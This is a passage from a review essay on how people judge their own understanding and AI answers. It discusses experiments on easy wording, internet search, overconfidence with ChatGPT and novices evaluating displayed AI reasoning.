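| Finds the writer credible | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

When a text agreed with what the students already believed, easy wording made them about one point more confident that they could decide and lowered their wish for an expert by about one point. (Some sentences in the paper's results section reverse the finding about experts, but its table of averages and its discussion match the version given here.) The rise in confidence was about 0.5 standard deviations and the drop in the wish for an expert about 0.7, using the standard deviation of the change across students. The earlier studies also reported medium to large effects.

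When a text contradicted the students' beliefs, easy wording made no reliable difference to any of the ratings. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that the disagreement reminded students of how little they knew, much as difficult wording did. If so, a novice reading an AI's answer would often not get this reminder on the questions that most need an expert, because she has no prior belief for the answer to contradict or already believes the AI's wrong answer.

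The students also had to explain their verdicts in a letter to the friend. When the text was difficult, about a third mentioned how hard it was to understand, but when it was easy, 14% or fewer mentioned how clear it was. The students were thus more aware of difficulty as a reason for doubt than of ease as a reason for trust.

But the difficult texts did not make students better judges of when to ask an expert, because students responded to the vocabulary, which is a poor guide to how hard a question is to settle. Someone who relies on it will ask an expert about a simple claim written in jargon and decide a difficult one alone if it is written in everyday words. For all four kinds of text, including the difficult ones, the most popular of the three statements was that students would rather read more and decide for themselves than rely on an expert.

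### Attempts to reduce the easiness effect

Scharrer and colleagues tried two ways of reminding readers of their limits. Telling readers that the topic was very complex reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The other was to let readers see that the claim was controversial, and accounts of how well this works differ. *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide* (Bromme, Britt and colleagues, 2013) studied well-educated laypeople. Its published summary reports that controversial content did not weaken the influence of easy wording on how much readers relied on themselves. The 2021 paper, reviewing the group's work, says that awareness of a controversy can reduce the easiness effect, though not completely. Both statements may be accurate if controversy makes all readers less sure of themselves but leaves most of the gap in confidence between readers of easy and difficult texts.

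Other researchers have found the same pattern. *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, a 2025 study of video summaries of research, reviews the earlier experiments and reports three recurring results. People who read easy texts trust the information more, feel more confident deciding alone and are less inclined to consult an expert than people who read difficult ones. The study also notes that many of the experiments used imagined situations. Participants said what they would like to do, but they did not have to find an expert, wait for a reply or pay. Their answers therefore probably overestimate how often people would consult an expert, and the difference between easy and difficult texts could be larger or smaller in practice.

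### When the answer is one search away

People may also overrate themselves because information is close at hand. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on internet search. In the basic design, some participants looked up explanations online and others did not, and everyone then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions that called for explanations. The people who had searched rated themselves higher.

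Information Literacy (2015) quotes a summary that lists the other explanations Fisher and colleagues tried to rule out. The effect remained when both groups spent the same time on the task and saw the same content. Searching did not make people more confident about everything, and participants had not misread the rating question as asking what they could do with the internet's help. People who had searched even expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions, and they connected more brain activity with better explanations. The effect depended on putting a question to a search engine, and it occurred even when the search found nothing useful.

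Eliseev and Marsh (2023) cite several other demonstrations that searching inflates people's estimates of what they know, and investigate why it happens. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported a related finding, that difficult trivia questions make people think of the internet, so that words such as "Google" distract them on a later task. A large replication project failed to reproduce this in 2018, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, with 117 participants, did not find it either. Fisher and colleagues measured something else, so these failures do not count against their result, but they are a reason to want independent replications of any finding in this area.

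Fisher and colleagues concluded that people confuse having access to an explanation with understanding it. This matters for novices because the mistake makes people overconfident. After looking things up, they feel better prepared for the next question, even if they have looked up nothing about it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that this confusion will grow as people put their questions to AI systems, but the search experiments did not involve such systems.

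### Applying the findings to an AI's reasoning

The easiness experiments apply best to AI reasoning because their texts argued for a single claim, as an AI's displayed reasoning does. The texts in the comprehension studies were mostly informational, and the expert explanations of zippers and can openers did not defend a disputed conclusion. If plain wording encourages people to decide alone, a novice should be more willing to judge an AI's answer after reading a tidy summary of its reasoning than after reading the raw trace, whether or not the answer is right. This is an inference, since the experiments compared wordings of short articles and not kinds of displayed reasoning.

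Writing out an explanation can show people that they understand a zipper less well than they thought, but it may not help them notice a wrong answer. The chemistry reader in the first section could write out every step of the AI's argument from memory. Her account would have no obvious gap, so she would have little reason to lower her rating of her own understanding. Writing it out would reveal any steps she had failed to take in, but not what the argument left out, which in her case is the crowding around the carbon atom.

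These studies did not measure false acceptance either. Most of the texts were accurate, and the early easiness experiments used invented claims to keep readers from relying on what they already knew. Two of the four texts in the climate experiment did argue for false claims, but the students had strong beliefs that made them wary of those claims. Researchers recorded what people felt they understood, agreed with or wanted to do, and did not ask them to find a mistake in a chain of reasoning. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) was, as far as its researchers knew, the first study to compare people's understanding of correct videos with their understanding of videos containing misconceptions.

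A newspaper reader who wants to know more has to look elsewhere, and may come across someone who disagrees. The climate students most liked the option of reading more and then deciding for themselves. A person using an AI system can do this by asking the same system for more explanation, which may be as easy to follow as the first answer and may repeat the same mistake.

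## How well people estimate their own performance after using AI

A person who answers questions with a chatbot's help and then guesses her score is judging both her own ability and the chatbot's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) collected such guesses in two studies, using the 20 law school logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had given to people working alone. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

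In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 questions beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question, and they rated their confidence after each answer on a 100-step scale. At the end they guessed how many questions they had got right using the AI. On average they guessed 16.5, but they got 13.0 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs.

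Study 1 had no group working without AI, so its comparison group was Jansen and colleagues' 2021 participants, who averaged 9.45. In Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people to use ChatGPT and 250 to work without it, and promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | People analysed | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
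| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

### Whether AI made the guesses worse

In Study 2, using ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their guesses of those scores by 3.5, so they overestimated themselves by nearly four questions with or without it. In Study 1, Fernandes and colleagues estimated about twice as much optimism among their ChatGPT users as among the people in the 2021 data, but the 2021 participants were a different sample, tested years earlier under somewhat different conditions. Study 2 is the better test because both its groups were recruited in the same way and received the same promise, and its results show no sign that AI increased the overestimate.

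A weakness of Study 2 is that the researchers dropped 43 of the 250 people working alone but only 5 of the 250 using ChatGPT, mostly for finishing implausibly fast. The group without AI was therefore more heavily filtered.

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institution, Aalto University, calls it concerning that people who used ChatGPT "all overestimated" how well they did. They overestimated on average, but the paper notes that some guessed very accurately. In Study 2, people who worked alone were just as far off.

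Confidence ratings were also only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with or without ChatGPT. In Study 2, ChatGPT users rated their right answers 86 on average and their wrong ones 83, while people working alone gave 78 and 73. The slider did not ask for a percentage chance of being right. If it had, the average rating for wrong answers given with ChatGPT would have been above the 75% threshold in the first section's examples, and a person who withheld only answers below that threshold would have let most of these errors through.

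### The vanishing skill gradient

Fernandes and colleagues also reported that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. This claim rests on a fitted model. Each person has a skill θ, and her chance of getting a question right is Φ(θ), where Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative function, which turns any number into a probability. Her guessed score depends on

Φ((θ + b)/σ).

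The parameter b measures the optimism that everyone in the group shares, and a higher σ means that people's guesses reflect their skill less. When σ is 1, everyone's guess shifts by the same amount on the skill scale, and when σ is above 1, people of different skill make more similar guesses. Fernandes and colleagues count the effect as present when b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

In Study 1, σ was 1.78 for the 2021 data and 1.01 for the people using ChatGPT. In Study 2, it was 1.53 without AI (95% interval 1.18 to 1.96) and 1.13 with ChatGPT (0.93 to 1.36). The two intervals overlap, and σ with ChatGPT could be 1 or well above 1.

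Suppose one person is skilled enough to get 7 of 20 answers right, and another to get 13. With the middle estimates from Study 2, the model predicts the following guesses.

| | Person who scores 7 | Person who scores 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without AI | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| Guess with AI | 11.7 | 16.3 |

With AI, a low scorer still overestimates their score by 4.7 questions and a high scorer by 3.3. People's guesses track their scores a little better with AI than without, but the familiar pattern of low scorers overestimating themselves most remains. The same pattern appears in the raw data. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

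Those groups are also uneven. Fernandes and colleagues meant them to be quarters, but so many people had the same score that the "bottom quarter" held 110 of the 246 participants. Of the others, 59 scored exactly 14, 55 scored exactly 15 and 22 scored exactly 16, and nobody scored higher. More than half the participants therefore scored between 14 and 16, close to what ChatGPT scored alone. Those three groups' guesses were nearly identical too (17.4, 17.4 and 17.7). With scores this close together, there is little difference in performance for people to be aware or unaware of, and the estimate of σ depends heavily on the 110 who scored 13 or less.

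The scores also measure different things with and without ChatGPT. Someone who scores 7 alone is weak at these logic questions, but someone who scores 7 with ChatGPT may instead have rejected many of its right answers. A flatter gradient among ChatGPT users therefore can't show that people who are bad at logic have become better at noticing it. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that AI may have left their participants equally skilled yet unaware of how they were doing.

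### Judging oneself and judging the AI

In Study 1, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. If a person does this throughout, her best guess at her own score is ChatGPT's score. She could know exactly how little logic she understands and still guess badly because she misjudges how well ChatGPT performs.

After the test, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many of the 20 questions ChatGPT would have solved by itself. The average answer was 17.7, about four more than it did solve. (The answers vary so much that a few people must have entered numbers above 20, but the two groups without such entries averaged 17.7 and 18.0.) Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 without ChatGPT, about two more than the people in the 2021 data did. So they overestimated both themselves and the AI, and the AI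 by more. They also believed ChatGPT had added 4.9 questions to their score, but the comparison with the 2021 data suggests it added about 3.5.

The size of the overestimate therefore depends on how accurate the model is. If ChatGPT had solved 17 of the 20 questions and participants had copied it as often as they did, their guesses of 16.5 would have been almost exactly right, though they would have known no more about logic or their own limits. Fernandes and colleagues did not tell participants how often ChatGPT was right, and participants who could not solve the questions had little way to find out.

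The finding that people who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately also needs care. Participants filled in a 31-item questionnaire rating their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. The more technical understanding people claimed, the more they overestimated their scores, but the correlation was only 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, or about 4% of the variation. The other two scales showed weaker links or none. Because the questionnaire recorded what people claimed to know, someone who rates herself generously on everything would get a high literacy score and give a high estimate of her performance, whatever she knew about AI.

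Robin Welsch, a co-author of the study, suggests in the Aalto announcement that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. The data are consistent with that, because technical understanding had no reliable link with scores in either study. But showing that learning about AI makes people overconfident would require a test of actual knowledge.

Commentators often describe such findings as AI making the Dunning–Kruger curve steeper. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review with no data of its own, objects that this image has only two variables, how good people are and how good they think they are. Koch adds the quality of what they produce and the accuracy of their confidence, and argues that AI lets these four vary separately. For example, two people can hand in the same answers when only one of them would spot an error in them. The distinction is useful, but Fernandes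 and colleagues measured only part of it, because their participants did not take a second test without ChatGPT. Koch also says the gap between people's scores and their guesses widens with AI, which Study 1 suggested but Study 2 did not find.

### Advice that is secretly wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a working paper from the Wharton business school, controlled when the AI gave wrong answers, which the study with logic questions did not. Its three experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 people, who answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on the test has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

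Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. In Study 1, run in a laboratory, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it opened it on a little over half the questions. They followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

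The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly, including those where they had the chatbot but did not open it. Study 3 also tested whether money and feedback helped.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 68.5% | 30.7% | 42.4% |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 81.0% | 45.5% | 64.2% |

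Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They observed people's answers but not how much thought went into them. More than half the unaided answers were wrong, so many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer on their own. Some of those who followed its advice may have worked out 10 cents themselves and then seen the same answer from the chatbot.

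That can't be the whole explanation, because wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone. If people in Study 1 who didn't open the chatbot did as well as those who had none, the figures imply that people who opened it when it was wrong were right only about 19% of the time, compared with 46% without it. People who choose to consult a chatbot may be weaker at the questions, so the effect of the advice could be smaller than this gap suggests. But in Study 2, people who used the chatbot regularly, with no time limit, were also right about 20% of the time when it was wrong.

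Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence over the whole test was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Accuracy rose much less, from 46% to about 51%, because half the chatbot's advice was wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore widened from about 20 points to about 26, whereas it stayed the same in the second logic study by Fernandes and colleagues. This is probably partly because Shaw and Nave's chatbot made far more mistakes than people would expect of ChatGPT on short puzzles. When the chatbot's answers were right, people scored 71%, which is not far below the average confidence of 77%. Their confidence would therefore have been roughly justified if the chatbot had been as good as it seemed.

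Participants did not adjust their confidence when the chatbot was wrong. For each additional question the chatbot was set to get wrong, their confidence fell by an estimated 1.1 points, with an interval from a drop of 2.9 to a rise of 0.6. In Study 3, where people rated each answer separately, they were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Those confidence ratings still contained some information. A rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. For a person who is right 56% of the time, about the average in that study, that would mean being right 61% of the time. Her confidence would therefore help her a little in choosing which answers to doubt, but it would not help her work out whether the chatbot had misled her.

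### What money and feedback changed

In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each question whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92% against 88%. They were therefore better than the other group at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

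The table shows that money and feedback helped less when the chatbot was wrong. They raised accuracy by about 15 points on those questions, compared with about 22 on the question each person answered without the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore left people 19 points below their unaided accuracy, up from 12. Participants still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

Shaw and Nave always gave money and feedback together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Feedback would have shown people that the chatbot was often wrong, but not whether they could check its answers. Money would have made them work harder, which helps with working out the price of a ball because almost anyone can do the arithmetic. Many of the people who got these questions wrong could have answered them correctly if they had tried harder. The chemistry reader in the first section is a novice in a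 way they were not, and paying her 20 cents or $20 would not have taught her about the crowding around the carbon atom.

### Confidence that still tracked performance

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for event planning. Participants wrote plans for a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each plan, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI from 1 to 7. The AI's advice was a plan that GPT-4 had generated in advance, the same for everyone. GPT-4 also scored the plans by counting how many steps of a model answer they contained.

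In their Study 2, the researchers randomly chose which of the 300 participants would get advice on the second and third events. People who were more confident in themselves beforehand wrote more complete plans, and this link was not reliably different for those who had advice. The researchers conclude that their participants were well calibrated and that advice did not impair this.

People's confidence before they began had a small link with how complete their plans were, at about 3 percentage points of completeness for each standard deviation of confidence. Their confidence in themselves after they finished, which is closer to a guess at one's score after a test, had no reliable link with completeness. The ratings also can't show calibration, because they are on a scale from 1 to 7 and are not probabilities.

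Their Study 1, in which 200 people chose whether to see the advice, suggests the opposite. People asked for the advice on 81% of the events, and among those who did, the more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined it, the more self-confident wrote more complete plans, but this link was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

How much people copied may explain why the two studies differ. In Study 1, 53% of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 25% in Study 2. When people copy a plan, its quality depends on the AI, so their opinion of their own planning can't predict it. Their own experience affects the result if they write much of the plan themselves, and most adults have organised enough dinners and trips to know roughly how good they are at it. Experience has less effect on the law school questions. Each has one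 right answer, so a participant can't improve on ChatGPT's choice by adding to it, and few people have had their logic marked often enough to know how good they are. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task.

People do not always overestimate their performance on tests either. In an experiment with 704 learners, described in a later section, those who received feedback on their metacognition underestimated it.

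Fisher and colleagues found that searching the internet makes people rate themselves higher on unrelated questions. If AI advice had the same effect, participants in the planning study who received it on two events should have felt surer of themselves before planning the last one alone, but they did not. The comparison is imperfect because event planning does not call for the explanations that Fisher and colleagues asked about, and because participants did not write their own questions to the AI, while the search effect depended on putting a question to a search engine.

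The researchers had secretly removed important steps from the AI's advice, one per event in Study 1 and three in Study 2. In Study 2, people who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. The difference was larger in Study 1, at 15% against 30%, but people there had chosen whether to see the advice. The chemistry reader faces the same kind of error, an account that reads well but leaves something out. Even though the planners were doing a familiar task, seeing the AI's advice made them less likely to think of what it lacked.

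## Experiments on judging displayed AI reasoning

The people in the previous section used AI to produce their own answers. In the experiments below, participants read an answer the AI has already given, often with its reasoning, and decide whether it is right. They are in the same position as the chemistry reader in the first section.

### Short explanations

Researchers studied explanations of AI outputs for years before chatbots displayed long reasoning traces. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues reported that people without technical training overrate how well they understand an AI model. In their study, 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers saw a model's individual predictions and how much each input had contributed to them. From these, participants tried to work out how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined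 it, as it had in earlier studies of everyday objects such as zippers and can openers.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice what a system can't do. They used systems that answer questions about pictures, and secretly fed them some pictures in greyscale. They kept only questions that a system answered correctly when the picture was in colour and wrongly when it was in greyscale. The 160 participants saw every picture in colour. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw a short explanation of each answer. Asked what season a photograph showed, one system answered "summer" from the colour version, explaining that the grass was green. From the greyscale version it answered "fall", explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

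Explanations like these generally raised people's ratings of the systems' competence, whether or not the systems had seen the colours, even though the explanations could have revealed that a system was guessing. The participants were not novices on the questions, since anyone can tell from a photograph whether it is summer. They misjudged the systems even though they could check each answer themselves.

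In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with how often the answers were right. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People could therefore use signals of doubt in the text, but these help only on questions where the model's confidence gives some indication that it may be wrong.

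### An experiment with entrance-exam problems

An experiment published in May 2026 comes closest to testing novices on an AI's reasoning. Online participants who had finished high school each judged an AI's answers to eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

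For each problem, participants first read the question and said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Those who said they knew had to give their own answer. Everyone then saw the AI's answer and answered yes or no on whether it was correct.

The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five displays, and each person saw the same kind throughout:

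- the answer alone;
- the answer with the model's reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model;
- the answer with a post-hoc argument that it was correct;
- the answer with post-hoc arguments for and against it.

One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x/(1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the AI correctly chose π²/4 − 2. The trace is long and repetitive. The model applies a symmetry rule, expresses doubt about it, derives it again and then confirms the answer several times. The summary states the rule in one sentence. For the post-hoc argument, the researchers told a model to explain why the AI's answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

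The case against this answer lists mistakes the AI could have made but didn't, such as forgetting to halve a quantity or getting a sign wrong in one step. Only a reader who can integrate can tell that the AI didn't make them.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
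| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 60.4% |

No group did much better than the 50% correct verdicts a person would average by accepting every answer or tossing a coin, since half the answers were wrong. The shares of correct verdicts reported here come from the paper's appendix and agree with the acceptance rates. The paper's main table gives slightly different shares for some displays.

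### Testing the paper's claims against its figures

The researchers conclude that traces and post-hoc arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The figures support this for the argument in favour, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4, but not for traces. People who saw a trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. They judged answers correctly as often as people who saw arguments for and against.

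The researchers also write that, compared with showing the answer alone, only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But the summary also did both, by smaller margins.

Another difficulty is the measure called false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It differs from false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. With traces, people accepted 54 of 100 wrong answers and 75 of 100 right ones, so false acceptance was 54% and false trust was 54 out of 129, or 42%. A person who accepted all eight answers would have a false acceptance rate of 100% but false trust of only 50%. False trust can therefore fall just because people accept more right answers, even if they are no better at catching errors. All four kinds of reasoning had lower false trust than the answer alone.

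The paper tests some of the differences for statistical significance, but its regressions compare the other displays only with the one showing arguments for and against. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high when people saw only the argument in favour as when they saw both sides (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70). The odds were 1.39 times as high when people saw only the answer as when they saw both sides, but this difference could not be distinguished from chance (95% interval 0.88 to 2.17). People accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 45 of 96 when they saw both sides.

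The regressions also show fewer correct verdicts with the answer alone than with arguments on both sides. However, a simpler comparison in the same appendix gives a gap of 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The regression's interval for this gap is also narrower than 192 verdicts per group could justify, even if every verdict came from a different person. The experiment is therefore too small to show that any display leads to less false acceptance than the answer alone.

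The best evidence that traces helped is that people accepted right answers more often with them (75 of 100) than without them (58 of 96). If all the verdicts were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. But each person gave four of these verdicts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

### What people did when they could not solve the problem

Before seeing the AI's answer or reasoning, people said whether they could solve the problem, so neither could influence what they said. When shown only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time. The figure was 47.4% for those who said they might solve it with more time and 46.7% for those who said they could not solve it.

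The paper reports only percentages for these groups, but readers can calculate the underlying counts because everyone judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What the person said first | Verdicts with the answer alone | Correct | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts with any display | Correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 35 | 80% | 7 of 18 | 96 | 75% | 18 of 45 |
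| Might solve it with more time | 97 | 47% | 26 of 47 | 468 | 57% | 114 of 224 |
| Cannot solve it | 60 | 47% | 19 of 31 | 420 | 55% | 128 of 223 |

People who said they knew the answer to a problem were much better than everyone else at judging the answer they were shown. But those who thought they might be able to solve it were hardly better than those who said they couldn't, and many of them may not have realised this. This middle group gave about half of all the verdicts.

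People who said they couldn't solve a problem accepted the AI's answer more often than people who thought they might solve it. The rates were 58% and 53% when they saw only the answer, and 63% and 58% across all five displays. In both cases, those who said they couldn't solve the problem also accepted more of the wrong answers than the other groups did. This may have been reasonable, because someone who can't do an integral but believes the AI usually can should accept its answer. They had no way to know that the researchers had chosen the answers so that half were wrong.

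Participants had to say yes or no, so they could not withhold a verdict even when they believed they did not know the solution. Under the scoring in the first section, where a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the people who saw only the answer would have scored −168 in total. If they had given verdicts only when they said they knew the solution, they would have scored +7 but withheld 157 of their 192 verdicts.

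These figures should be read with caution because the 35 verdicts came from at most 24 people, and a few strong students could have supplied most of them. Among verdicts made with traces, only 11 came from people who said they knew the answer. The figures also can't show whether individuals noticed which problems were beyond them, because the same pattern would appear if some participants were better at science and knew it.

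The arguments for and against reduced false acceptance only among people who thought they might solve the problem, from 26 of 47 with the answer alone to 15 of 45 with both arguments. Among those who said they couldn't, it was 61% in both cases (19 of 31 and 28 of 46). Objections may be more useful to someone who knows enough to check them. The researchers conclude that hearing both sides protects even lay users, but they base this on false trust, which fell because people who said they couldn't solve the problem accepted more of the right answers. With traces and with summaries, this group accepted 51% of the wrong answers. The groups are too small to establish that any of these displays is better than another for novices.

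A later section describes oversight experiments in which people read opposing arguments for different answers.

### Feeling helped

After each verdict, participants who had seen reasoning said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the arguments in favour, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. Only the traces came from the model's work on the problem. The arguments in favour, which participants most often found helpful, came from a model that had been given the answer and told to defend it.

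Participants accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they said its trace had helped and 36% of the time when they said it had not. The AI was right a little more often when they felt helped, 55% of the time compared with 44%, but that difference was far too small to justify the gap in acceptance. Participants accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and 11 of 49 when they did not.

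The cause is unclear because participants gave their verdict first, so some may have said that the reasoning helped because they had already agreed with it. But if people do judge an answer by whether its reasoning made sense to them, the experiment shows how unreliable that is, since a right answer can have a confusing trace and a wrong answer can have a clear one.

### Changing the layout of the reasoning

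*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams that show the main stages first and the details on request. Its 18 participants, some with no background in computing, summarised the model's strategy more accurately with the diagrams than with the raw text, and found it less effort. A better layout might also help people find mistakes in long traces, but these results don't show that, because understanding a strategy is different from judging whether it works.

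Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a clearer layout helps people judge a model's solutions. He had the model divide its solutions into separate steps, each containing what a reader needs to check it, with links between steps that depend on one another. Eighty online participants judged four solutions to school-level arithmetic word problems, two right and two wrong. The structured version was shown to 37 of them, and the other 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text.

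People who saw the structured version rated it as more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw ordinary text, a difference well within chance. Of the 37 people with the structured version, 13 caught at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text, a gap that is suggestive but could also be chance. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the layout. People's ratings of the layout did not show whether it helped them.

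*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, saw the same problem in all six formats. Some versions contained one planted error, and participants had to identify the wrong step or say that there was no error.

| Format | Flagged an error in a sound version | Found the planted error | Chose the format as their favourite |
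|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| A series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A plan, then the steps | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A general template, then the solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |
| The commonest answer from five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |

More participants chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors than chose any other, but it led to the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they check. The plan format supports this, since it was the overall favourite but did badly both at helping people find real errors and at avoiding false alarms. The case is less clear for the series of smaller questions, because it was second best for finding real errors and the false alarms involve very few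 people. If participants saw about equal numbers of sound and faulty versions, the false-alarm rates of 20.8% and 7.7% represent five people and two people.

The high rates of finding errors are weak evidence that novices can judge an AI's reasoning. The problems were school arithmetic, questions answerable from a supplied text, and logic puzzles, so most participants could probably have solved them. Participants also saw several versions of the same solution, and an error in one would stand out against the others. They could answer "I cannot determine", but the results do not include how many did.

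### Giving people something to check

A reader who can't assess the reasoning might still compare it with a source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which participants saw a claim, a model's verdict on it and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the uncertainty, and the rest no explanation. Everyone could open two passages of evidence before accepting or declining the verdict. The explanations did not increase overreliance on the model compared with no explanation. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

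By contrast, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But they also found that sources people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers, according to *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026). The evidence passages may therefore explain why Warren and colleagues saw no increase in reliance.

Checking a source works best for claims that a passage can confirm or refute. The chemistry reader could look up every claim she was shown and still miss what the reasoning left out.

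Martin-Boyle and colleagues built an interface that compares an AI's answers about scientific papers with the papers themselves, marking claims that the papers do not support and claims that the answers leave out. In their experiment, 26 researchers questioned an AI about papers and then edited text it had generated, using both the new interface and an ordinary one with source citations. They trusted the AI less after using the new interface, but they were no less confident in their finished text, and the amount they changed the AI's text did not reliably differ between the interfaces.

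The researchers found the extra detail useful but cluttered, and they were working under time pressure. As experts, they should have been better able than most people to act on a warning. Their doubts about the AI grew, but they kept using its text much as before because checking it properly was hard work.

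## Experiments that let people answer "I don't know"

The people who judged the entrance-exam answers had to say yes or no, even on problems they had just said they could not solve. Shaw and Nave measured how sure people were of their answers, but not whether they would have preferred not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five online experiments that let people decline to answer. The 3,132 participants typed answers to six questions about visual details in films. In each experiment, some participants could get advice from a language model and the rest worked without it.

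Two of the researchers read the answers and counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as withheld answers. They counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

### Questions the AI would get wrong

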